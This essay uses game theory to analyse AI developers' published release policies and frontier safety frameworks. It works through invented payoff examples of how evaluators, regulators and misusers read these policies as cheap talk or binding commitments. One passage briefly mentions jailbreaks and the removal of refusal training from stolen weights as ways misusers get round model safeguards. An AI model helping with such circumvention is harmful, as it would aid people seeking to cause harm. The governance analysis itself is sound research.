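# Published release policies as commitments in games between AI developers, external evaluators, regulators and misusers

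## Release policies, the people who react to them, and the game theory needed

A release policy is an AI developer's published statement of the conditions under which it will release, restrict or withhold a model. Most of these statements are part of longer documents about severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. External evaluators, regulators, competitors and people who want to use a model to hurt someone read these policies and plan around them, and the developer knows this when it writes the policy. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, is a way to work out what each party will do when it anticipates the others.

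### What a release policy contains

Nearly all of these policies assume that a developer can name in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and then test for them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes these abilities as a proxy for risk, meaning that once a model reaches a "capability threshold", the developer presumes it too dangerous to use without extra protection. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, surveyed twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The threats it found most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

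It is hard to test whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, as Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the approach, explains in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and count how many manage to make a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly rely on quick tests, such as questions about biology, that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the threshold, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because answering exam questions is different from guiding somebody through laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, which requires safeguards once tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

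Some of the safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model. Others limit what users can get out of the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its outputs, or restricting the riskier functions to people the company has vetted.

The part of a release policy that matters most to outsiders is what the developer does if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, has a fairly clear if-then clause for this case. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI does not deploy models at that level "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently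 minimized". At the next level up, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development.

Much depends on "meaningful" and "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides what both words mean. Pistillo reports that critics made this complaint about similar wording in the framework's 2023 edition, and he cites a British government recommendation that thresholds be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them. The clause may also change. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the firmest promises to delay now depend on what competitors are doing.

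All twelve policies that METR surveyed describe safeguards on deployment and how the company will update the policy. Nine contain a condition for halting deployment (METR found none in those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA), and eight contain a condition for halting development.

### From GPT-2 to twelve published frameworks

Developers withheld models before they had policies for doing so. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November. OpenAI chose this "staged release" for one model, without a general rule that outsiders could have applied to the next.

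METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 under the organisation's earlier name, ARC Evals, lists what a good policy should cover: the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, the protections needed, the tests, the response if protections fall behind, and some way for others to check that the company is following the policy. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week before. METR argued that people who disagree about AI risk could support the same policy, because those who expect dangerous abilities soon should expect it to restrict developers soon, while those who think the worry overblown should expect it to require little more than testing. This argument depends on accurate tests, as METR acknowledged, and on developers doing what they wrote. METR hoped that adopting a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer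 would react to danger, but said in the same document that it expected voluntary promises to be insufficient.

Karnofsky's primer named the general form of these policies "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays if necessary. "Commitment" has its everyday meaning here, which leaves open whether the promise binds the developer. By the time the primer appeared, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had done so. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no such framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. It also lists IBM and Samsung, whose documents cover other topics.

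### Who reacts, and what they have to guess

The developer knows the most, because it has the test results and knows how hard its staff looked for problems and what it would lose by delaying. Its goals are less obvious. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) assumes that AI companies maximise commercial return from the technology. That seems too narrow for a company whose staff may sincerely fear a catastrophe, but commercial return is certainly one of its motives, and it matters most when a finished model is waiting to launch.

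An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety evidence. Evaluators want their public judgements to be right and want to keep the access they need for their work, and these aims can conflict. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. In return, Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. An evaluator may therefore know nearly as much about a model as the developer does, but it does not make the final decisions. Anthropic's policy gives the final judgement about a risk report and the resulting deployment plans to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, with approval from the board and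 an oversight trust in some cases.

Regulators, roughly as Zhang and colleagues describe them, want to reduce risk without stifling a useful industry. They see what the developer publishes and whatever else the law lets them demand. A misuser, someone who wants to use a released model to cause harm, sees none of the internal tests but can try the model once it is out. Karnofsky's primer describes two ways around a model's safeguards. "Jailbreaks" are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules, and anyone with access to the weights can undo the refusal training altogether. Rival developers want customers and a technical lead. Because they build similar systems, they can probably guess what the developer has found better than a regulator can.

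Evaluators, regulators, misusers and rival developers all have to act before they know what the developer will do with a bad test result. An evaluator deciding whether to spend months on a review would like to know if an unwelcome finding could stop a launch. A regulator with few inspectors needs to watch the developer closely unless it can rely on the developer to restrain itself. A misuser has to decide whether to wait for the new model or put the effort into some other route, and a rival has to judge whether it has time to finish its own safety work. The developer, in turn, has to guess what each of them expects it to do.

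Reading the policy closely helps outsiders only to a point, because deciding whether its condition has been met takes judgement. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model. In that document, dated one day earlier, the company judged, with stated uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner rightly points out that both can be true. METR had written on 5 November that it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An outsider whose plans depended on the condition being met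 would have struggled to say when that happened.

The "then" part of an if-then commitment also leaves the developer room to choose its response. When OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it prepared the model for release with stronger safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*. It held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both responses are compatible with a promise not to deploy until the risk is low enough.

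### A two-move game

Suppose a regulator has announced that it will investigate any developer that releases a model without running a full set of safety tests. Both sides know that the model in this case is harmless. The developer moves first and either runs the tests or skips them. If it skips them, the regulator either investigates or does nothing. Payoffs are numbers that show how much each side likes each outcome. The payoffs here are invented, and the developer's comes first in each cell.

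| | Regulator investigates if the developer skips | Regulator lets it pass if the developer skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Developer skips | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Testing delays the launch, so the developer gets 3 instead of the 5 it would get from an undisturbed launch. The regulator likes to have the test record. Investigating after the fact ties up its staff to establish what it already knows, so it gets 1 if it investigates and 2 if it doesn't. The two cells in the top row are identical because the columns are *strategies*, complete plans that cover what a player would do even at a point the game may never reach.

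A player's *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player expects the others to do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so no player has an incentive to deviate, as Zhang and colleagues put it. This game has two, leaving aside strategies that involve chance. In one, the developer skips testing and the regulator lets it pass. The developer gets 5 instead of the 3 it would get by testing, and the regulator gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get by investigating. In the other, the developer tests because the regulator would investigate a skip. Skipping would reduce the developer's payoff from 3 to 0, and the regulator gets 3 whatever it plans, since it never has to act on the plan.

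The second equilibrium is flawed because the regulator's threat works only if nobody tests it. *Backward induction* finds the flaw by solving the game from the end. Once the developer has skipped, the regulator gets 1 by carrying out the threat and 2 by letting the skip pass, so it lets it pass. A developer that expects this gets 3 by not skipping and 5 by skipping, so it skips, and only the first equilibrium survives.

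The general requirement is *subgame perfection*, which means that the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. A subgame is any part of the game that can stand as a game of its own and starts at a point where the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far. This requirement rules out threats that nobody would carry out when the time came, and promises that nobody would keep. Announcing a threat or promise makes no difference if the announcement changes none of the payoffs (economists call such messages cheap talk). For example, the requirement rules out a developer's promise to withhold a dangerous model if releasing it would be the developer's best action once the bad result is in and the model is ready.

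The analysis so far assumed that the regulator knew the model was harmless, but regulators usually don't know this. Suppose instead that the model is dangerous with probability 0.3 and only the developer knows whether it is. If the model is dangerous and the developer skipped the tests, the regulator gets 4 from investigating and 0 from letting it pass. A developer with a dangerous model gets only 1 from testing, because the tests will expose the problem. The other payoffs are unchanged.

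A regulator that sees a skip must now form a belief, the probability *b* that the model is dangerous. Investigating is worth 4*b* + 1(1 − *b*), or 1 + 3*b*, and letting it pass is worth 2(1 − *b*), so the regulator investigates whenever *b* is above 0.2. Subgame perfection does not help here because the regulator cannot tell which of two situations it is in, and the game has no smaller part that can be analyzed on its own. The usual tool is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs. Each player's strategy must be a best response at every point, given its beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule (the rule for updating probabilities on evidence) wherever the rule applies.

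One finds such an equilibrium by trying the candidates:

- If both kinds of developer skip, a skip carries no information and *b* stays at 0.3. The regulator investigates, both get 0, and both would rather have tested.
- If only the developer with a dangerous model skips, a skip gives it away. It gets 0, and would have had 1 from testing.
- If only the developer with a harmless model skips, the regulator lets every skip pass, and the other kind copies it to get 5.
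- If both test, neither wants to change, provided that the regulator would put at least 0.2 on danger if it ever did see a skip, and would investigate.

Only the last survives, and everyone tests even if the players can randomise. The threat to investigate was empty when the regulator knew the model was harmless, but it works now because a regulator that cannot rule out danger would carry it out.

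If the probability of danger falls from 0.3 to 0.1, everyone skipping and everyone testing are both equilibria. When both kinds of developer skip, *b* is 0.1 and the regulator lets them pass. When both kinds test, Bayes' rule does not determine *b* because nobody skips, so the regulator can believe that any developer that did skip would be dangerous. Which equilibrium occurs depends on how the regulator would interpret an unexpected skip, and the payoffs do not determine that.

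## When an announcement is talk and when it is a commitment

Suppose a developer announces that it will withhold its next model if an outside test finds the model dangerous. Whether anyone should change their plans in response depends on what the developer would have done anyway and what it would lose by breaking its word.

Some announcements only forecast what the speaker would do anyway. If releasing a dangerous model would cost the developer more than it earned, the developer will withhold the model with or without an announcement, and outsiders who understood its interests could have predicted this. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a firm's threat to cut its price if a competitor does so as "no more than a communication of one's own incentives".

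Cheap talk requires no sacrifice from the speaker, binds nobody, and cannot be verified. The speaker could have said the opposite just as easily. The term is not an insult, and a forecast can be cheap talk and still be accurate.

A costly signal is an act that reveals something about whoever performs it, because someone of a different type would not have found it worth the sacrifice. The usual example, from the economist Michael Spence, is a degree that only able workers think worth the effort.

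A commitment is an act that makes it impossible or damaging for someone to depart from a course they have announced. Schelling's example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he won't go above $16,000. Saying so won't convince a seller who knows what the house is worth to him. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he won't do it, and he only has to show the seller the bet. However, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it.

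Schelling noticed that a loud declaration can sometimes also bind the speaker. A buyer who declares his limit is committed to it if paying more would cause him an intolerable loss of prestige and people would certainly find out. The same sentence can therefore be talk from one speaker and a commitment from another. Game theorists took some time to absorb this. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, points out that the theory of the 1950s mostly left out the problem of whether people can bind themselves, and that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to change this, credited Schelling with showing how much depends on it.

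Writers on AI policy use these words more loosely. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts pledges as "costly signals" if backing down would bring political, reputational or monetary losses. The prospect of those losses makes a pledge a commitment in Schelling's sense. The cost of a degree is different because the student bears it whatever happens next.

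### What talk can and cannot do

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that listeners sometimes have reason to believe cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make, because it still affects what they do, and the speaker may be worse off if they make a mistake. In their example, an employer has one job that suits an able worker and one that suits a less able worker, and the applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her and believe the answer. If she wants the demanding job either way, perhaps because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

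Most real conversations fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's, and finds that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

In an invented example, a developer knows its model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator, who thinks every value equally likely, will impose precautions equal to its best guess of the risk. The developer wants precautions 10 points lighter than the true risk. For each side, precautions that are too heavy or too light by the same amount, measured from its own target, are equally bad. The regulator can't take an exact figure from the developer at face value, because the developer would report 10 points too few, the regulator would add them back, and the developer would then subtract 20.

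A developer can credibly report its model's risk as "low" or "high", provided that the words mean below 70 and above 70. The regulator answers "low" with precautions of 35 and "high" with 85, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is at 80 wants precautions of 70, which is much closer to 85 than to 35, so it says "high". It would understate the risk slightly if it could, but saying "low" would bring precautions much lighter than it wants. A developer that wanted precautions at least 25 points lighter than the regulator does would say "low" at any level of risk, and the regulator would learn nothing.

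There is always another equilibrium, called "babbling", in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker, knowing this, says anything at all. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd when the speaker has no motive to lie, because people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. So I would not dismiss a release policy just because a babbling equilibrium exists.

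A promise to withhold a model is about what the speaker will do later, so the listener also has to check whether it is *self-committing*. Farrell and Rabin use this term for a message that the speaker wants to carry out once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the Italian place" is self-committing when two friends want to eat together, because the speaker expects the other to turn up there. A promise to work hard on a joint project is not self-committing if each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does. It isn't self-signalling either, since a slacker also wants a hard-working partner.

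A message can be self-committing even if the sender would send it whatever she intended to do. Suppose two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis's announcement that she will hunt stag is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by hunting stag too and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, concluded that such an announcement should carry no weight, since the sender would make it whatever she intended.

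Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. The experiments that Clark, Kay and Sefton report in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* partly support both views. Talk moved players towards the better outcome, but agreements were fragile in games where each player, like Artemis, strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice. Farrell and Rabin admit that people also seem to lie less than the theory predicts, but that is little reassurance when a company has a finished product and a lot of money at stake.

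### The release game

Suppose an AI developer has a new model that is dangerous with probability 0.2, and the developer cannot tell by itself whether it is. An external evaluator can run a test that costs the evaluator 2, catches 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Release is worth 10 to the developer and withholding is worth 0. If the developer releases a dangerous model, it loses 6 and the public suffers harm of 50. The evaluator's payoff is the harm its test averts minus the cost of the test. Customers pay the developer 1 extra in total if an outsider runs the test, whatever the result. All of these numbers are invented.

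The developer first announces that it will withhold the model if the test finds danger. The evaluator then decides whether to test, both sides see the result, and the developer releases the model or withholds it. These are the expected payoffs:

| | Developer | Evaluator | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, model released | 8.8 | 0 | 10 |
| Test, model released whatever the result | 9.8 | −2 | 10 |
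| Test, model withheld after a finding | 9.16 | 6 | 2 |

Suppose first that nothing binds the developer. If a test finds that the model is dangerous, the developer still releases it, because release brings in 10 − 6 = 4 and withholding brings in nothing. The evaluator anticipates this and expects to spend 2 on a test that averts no harm, so it doesn't test. The developer releases an untested model and gets 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 on average.

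Now suppose the developer cannot go back on the promise. The test produces a finding with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the evaluator expects testing to avert harm of 0.16 × 50 = 8 at a cost of 2. It therefore tests. The developer releases the model 84% of the time, including the 4% of cases in which the model is dangerous and the test misses the danger. The developer's expected payoff is 0.84 × 10 − 0.04 × 6 + 1 = 9.16.

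The developer gains from binding itself with the promise. It loses 4 in the 16% of cases where it has to withhold, or 0.64 on average, but the test brings in 1 from customers. A promise to withhold only some of the time might reduce the loss. If customers paid less than 0.64 extra, the developer would rather not make the promise, even though it would still make the public much safer.

The unenforced promise fails both of Farrell and Rabin's checks. It isn't self-committing, because once the test has produced the finding, the developer prefers a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 0. It also isn't self-signalling, because the developer most wants the evaluator to believe the promise when the developer intends to break it. A test followed by release regardless of the result would give the developer 9.8, the highest payoff in the table.

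A penalty for reneging, which here means releasing the model after a finding, repairs this if it is at least 4. (At exactly 4 the developer is indifferent, and I assume it keeps its word.)

A developer that gains 4 by reneging would still be 1 better off after a penalty of 3. If there is only an even chance that anyone will impose the penalty, it has to be at least 8. The calculation is the same whether the developer would lose the money to a court, to a business partner or through lost customers. If the penalty is large enough, the developer keeps its promise and never pays it. Schelling made a similar point about the legal "right" of corporations to be sued. Companies don't like being sued, but one that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract, because others could not rely on its promises.

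The evaluator must also be able to tell when the developer has reneged. In the release game this is easy, because a test either finds danger or doesn't. Schelling warned that any visible loophole weakens a threat. He gave an example from 1950, when the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The agency had not fixed the base amounts and would set them partly by judgement, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. The "sufficiently minimized" clause in OpenAI's framework has the same problem, because a penalty of any size is useless if the developer decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

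### Why a sensible developer breaks a sensible promise

In the release game, the developer's best plan at the start is to withhold release after a finding, but once there is a finding, its best action is to release. Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent*. The best choice changes because the evaluator has already run the test, so keeping the promise can no longer influence the decision to test and would only leave the developer worse off. This happens even though the developer's goals are the same and it has learned nothing it had not anticipated.

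Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found this pattern in government policy. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, dams and levees are worth building. A government can announce that it will never build dams or levees there, but people who understand its incentives will build houses anyway, and the government will then protect them. Patent policy has a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone use it freely, but inventors who expect that have less reason to invent.

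Their two-period version shows where the problem comes from. Let *S* be what the policymaker wants to maximise, π₂ its policy in the second period, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ what other people do in each period. A policymaker who waits until the second period treats *x*₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A policymaker who chooses π₂ at the start also has to count its effect on what people do in the first period, while they are still forming expectations. This adds a term to the left-hand side:

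(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The two choices agree only if this extra term is zero, which means that either people's early decisions don't depend on the policy they expect, or the policymaker doesn't care about those decisions. In the release game, the early decision is the evaluator's choice to test. That choice depends on what the evaluator expects the developer to do with a finding, and the developer cares about it because of the extra payment from customers.

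Kydland and Prescott stress that even a policymaker who takes the whole future into account at every step ends up with a worse result, because in the second period nothing makes it consider how people's expectations of its choice affected their decisions in the first. Hiring more far-sighted executives would therefore not solve the developer's problem unless they also had different interests.

### Careful and careless developers

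Some developers may have different interests. The developer described so far, which loses 6 from releasing a dangerous model, is *careless*. Suppose that a *careful* developer would lose 12, perhaps because its staff would be horrified and many would leave. After a finding, release is worth 10 − 12 = −2 to the careful developer, so it withholds the model even without a penalty. An evaluator that knew the developer was careful would test the model, and the announcement would only be an accurate forecast.

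The evaluator usually doesn't know whether the developer is careful. A careless developer makes the same announcement, because it gains 1 from customers if the evaluator tests and can release the model anyway. The evaluator therefore can't use the announcement to tell the two types apart, just as an employer learns nothing from Sally's claim about her ability when she wants the better-paid job regardless. If the evaluator thinks the developer is careful with probability *p*, a test averts expected harm of 8*p* but lowers the evaluator's payoff by 2, so it tests only if *p* is above 25%. Below that, the careful developer is worse off because a careless one would make the same announcement. It gets 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 7.6 without a test, and would have had 0.84 × 10 − 0.04 × 12 + 1 = 8.92 with one.

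Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's statement of its ethical commitments signals ethical intent only if companies that make such statements reliably behave differently from those that don't.

Suppose the evaluator puts *p* at 10%, so that talk alone won't get a test, and the developer can choose to accept a penalty for releasing after a finding. A penalty of 3 is too small to help. If accepting it were enough to get a test, the careless developer would accept, release regardless and take the penalty whenever there was a finding, for an average of 9.8 − 0.16 × 3 = 9.32, which is more than 8.8. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe the same problem when they ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public pledge reassures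 only if even an aggressive government would expect to lose more than it gained by breaking it, because otherwise such a government can feign restraint and wait.

A penalty of 4 gets the evaluator to test, but it doesn't reveal the developer's type. Both types accept the penalty, since even the careless developer gets 9.16 with it, more than the 8.8 it gets without it. Both then withhold after a finding, so the evaluator no longer needs to know which type it faces.

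For the penalty to separate the types, the careless developer must prefer to refuse it. This happens if customers pay only 0.5 extra for a test instead of 1:

| Customers pay 0.5 for a test; penalty of 4 | Accepts and is tested | Refuses and is not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 8.42 | 7.6 |
| Careless developer | 8.66 | 8.8 |

Only the careful developer accepts, so the evaluator learns the developer's type from its choice and tests only a developer that accepted. The penalty doesn't affect the careful developer, because it wouldn't release a model after a finding anyway. The careless developer would have to give up releases it wants to make, and the half unit it would gain from customers doesn't make up for that.

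A developer could also prove that it is careful by spending money in advance, for example on facilities for outside testers. If customers again pay 1, a test is worth 1.32 to a careful developer, which uses the result to avoid releases it would regret, and only 1 to a careless developer, which ignores the result. An expense between 1 and 1.32 therefore separates them, because the careless developer would also pay anything less than 1 and the careful developer wouldn't pay more than 1.32. With an expense of 1.2, the careful developer ends up with 7.72, only slightly more than the 7.6 it would get without a test. Accepting a penalty of 4 instead would have left it with 8.92. Rosenstock sees a similar tension in practice, where companies can send cheap signals without changing much, but may be unable to send expensive ones and still compete successfully.

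All of this assumes that the developer's type and the value of a release stay the same between the announcement and the finding. Patell and Guest doubt both assumptions in their own setting, because governments change and the gains from breaking a pledge may grow enormously as AI improves. Even a modest change can upset the release game. If release turns out to be worth 15 instead of 10 when the model is ready, the careful developer gains 3 by releasing a model it knows is dangerous, and an evaluator that trusted its word will have tested for nothing. A penalty of 4 would still stop the careful developer, but the careless one would now gain 9 by reneging, so it would release despite the penalty.

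## What committing first is worth

A developer that can bind itself still has to decide what to promise. So far the developer in the release game has either promised to withhold after every finding of danger or made no binding promise, but it could choose something in between. The standard tool for finding the best promise is a model of competition that the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published in 1934. One firm, the leader, announces how much it will produce, and another firm, the follower, sees this and chooses its own quantity. The leader must be unable to undo its announcement, and in the release game the penalty of 4 for reneging holds the developer to its promise.

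### The leader's best commitment

Let *x* be the leader's strategy, which may be *mixed*, meaning that the leader chooses among its actions with fixed probabilities. Let *u*₁(*x*, *y*) be the leader's payoff when the follower answers with *y*, and let BR(*x*) be the set of the follower's best responses to *x*. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader chooses the *x* that solves

max over *x* of [ max over *y* in BR(*x*) of *u*₁(*x*, *y*) ],

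and the follower plays the *y* that attains the inner maximum. The inner maximum is a tie-breaking rule. If several responses are equally good for the follower, it picks the one the leader likes best. All strong Stackelberg equilibria of a game therefore give the leader the same payoff, as Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček (2021) note in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games*. In the weak version, the follower breaks ties against the leader.

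A leader that can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game in which both players move at once. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves this for two-player games. The main reason is that the leader can always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy, or to another strategy if that is better. The follower's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the leader's, so the follower either plays it or breaks a tie in the leader's favour. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players, which matters here because a release policy has several audiences.

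The result also fails if the leader can commit only to a single action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. When both move at once, each shows heads half the time and the leader gets 0 on average. A leader that has to commit openly to heads loses 1 every time, but one that commits to tossing the coin still gets 0 on average. Police who patrol airports have the same problem. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes software based on Stackelberg games that plans such patrols in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. If the schedule is random, an attacker who watches for weeks can learn how often the police check each terminal but not where they will be tomorrow.

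The leader can also gain by randomising. Suppose it commits to one action and the follower strictly prefers the response the leader wants. If a different action would give the leader a better result against that response, the leader can commit to playing it with a small probability and gain without changing the response. In games without exact ties, a single action can therefore be the leader's best commitment only if it is part of a Nash equilibrium, as *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves.

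### Withholding a quarter of the time

A developer that promises to withhold after every finding could instead promise to withhold a little less often, and the evaluator would still test.

Suppose the developer commits to withhold after a randomly chosen share *q* of findings. A test now averts expected harm of 8*q* and still costs the evaluator 2, so the evaluator tests if *q* is at least 0.25. If tested, the developer gets 9.8 when it never withholds, and withholding after every finding lowers that by 0.64 on average, so its payoff is 9.8 − 0.64*q*. The developer therefore does best with *q* = 0.25, the lowest share at which the evaluator still tests.

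| Developer withholds after | Developer | Evaluator | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings (so no test) | 8.8 | 0 | 10 |
| A quarter of findings | 9.64 | 0 | 8 |
| Half of findings | 9.48 | 2 | 6 |
| All findings | 9.16 | 6 | 2 |

The developer's best promise is to withhold after 25% of findings. At exactly 25%, the evaluator is indifferent between running the test and skipping it, and under the strong tie-breaking rule it runs the test. If it skipped the test when indifferent, the developer could promise 26% instead and lose less than 0.01.

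The developer gains 0.48 by promising only enough to get the evaluator to test, rather than promising to withhold every time, but the public suffers 6 more in expected harm. The developer has no reason to promise more, because it counts only part of the damage a dangerous model does. The ability to commit therefore certainly helps the developer, but it protects the public only as much as the developer's audience demands. A regulator that helped developers bind themselves, without any say in what they promised, might achieve very little.

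Checking a randomised promise would be hard. A developer that keeps this one still releases after three findings in four, so a single release doesn't show that it broke the promise. To keep the chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer below 5%, an evaluator would have to see eleven findings in a row end in release. Since only 16% of tests produce a finding, that would take about 69 models on average. The developer also has a motive to cheat because it gains 4 from every release after a finding, whereas a player in a mixed Nash equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it mixes.

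The developer could tie the decision to a public draw, such as a lottery number announced after the finding, and withhold the model if the last two digits are between 00 and 24. Anyone who knew of the finding could then check each case, and a penalty of 4 would again be enough. However, a company is unlikely to want to explain that it used a lottery to decide to release a model it knew was dangerous.

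A more natural partial promise covers only some kinds of danger. If findings came in four equally common and equally harmful kinds, promising to withhold after one kind would give everyone the same payoffs as the lottery, and outsiders could check in each case whether the developer kept the promise. So a narrow release policy can bind a developer tightly but prevent little harm.

### When the audience might misread the commitment

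Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a similar example in which a leader raises its payoff from 2 to 3.5 by committing to take its worse action half the time. He points out that the whole gain depends on the follower observing the commitment. Followers rarely observe a release policy perfectly, because they see its wording but not how strictly the company will interpret it.

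Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of misperception eliminates the advantage of moving first. His example concerns competing firms. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, analyse a version whose payoffs also fit a developer that chooses strict or loose internal rules and an evaluator that decides whether to work with it. The developer's payoff comes first.

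| | Evaluator works with the developer | Evaluator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Loose rules | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the evaluator can see the rules, it works with a strict developer and avoids a loose one, so the developer chooses strict rules and gets a payoff of 2. Suppose instead that the evaluator misreads the rules 1% of the time. If it is certain that the developer chose strict rules, it will attribute any sign of loose rules to its own error and work with the developer anyway. The developer can then adopt loose rules and get 3, so strict rules cannot be part of an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In the only such equilibrium, the developer chooses loose rules and the evaluator stays away whatever it sees. The same argument works for any error rate above zero.

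Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. With a 1% error rate, the game has another equilibrium in which the developer chooses strict rules 99% of the time. The evaluator always works with a developer that looks strict, and works with one that looks loose about 49% of the time. Loose rules are then as common as misreadings, so a developer that looks loose is equally likely to be loose or strict, and the evaluator is indifferent between working with it and not. The developer gets 1.99, almost as much as if the evaluator made no errors. With a 10% error rate, it still gets 1.875. A slightly unclear policy can therefore keep most of its value, as long as outsiders sometimes act on signs of loose rules, even though those signs may be mistaken.

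Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium people will reach. Oechssler and Schlag modelled populations of players who gradually change their strategies in response to results. Most of the processes they studied could end with no commitment, and several always did.

People did better in the laboratory experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998). Twenty pairs of students played a similar game at each level of noise, for five rounds with a new partner every time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders choosing the commitment action rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise it rose from 7 to 14, which matched the last round of the game without noise. After every round, the followers opened an envelope that showed what the leader had really done. Someone reading a release policy may wait years to find out how strictly the company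 applied it, or may never find out, so I expect misreadings to do more damage there than in the experiment.

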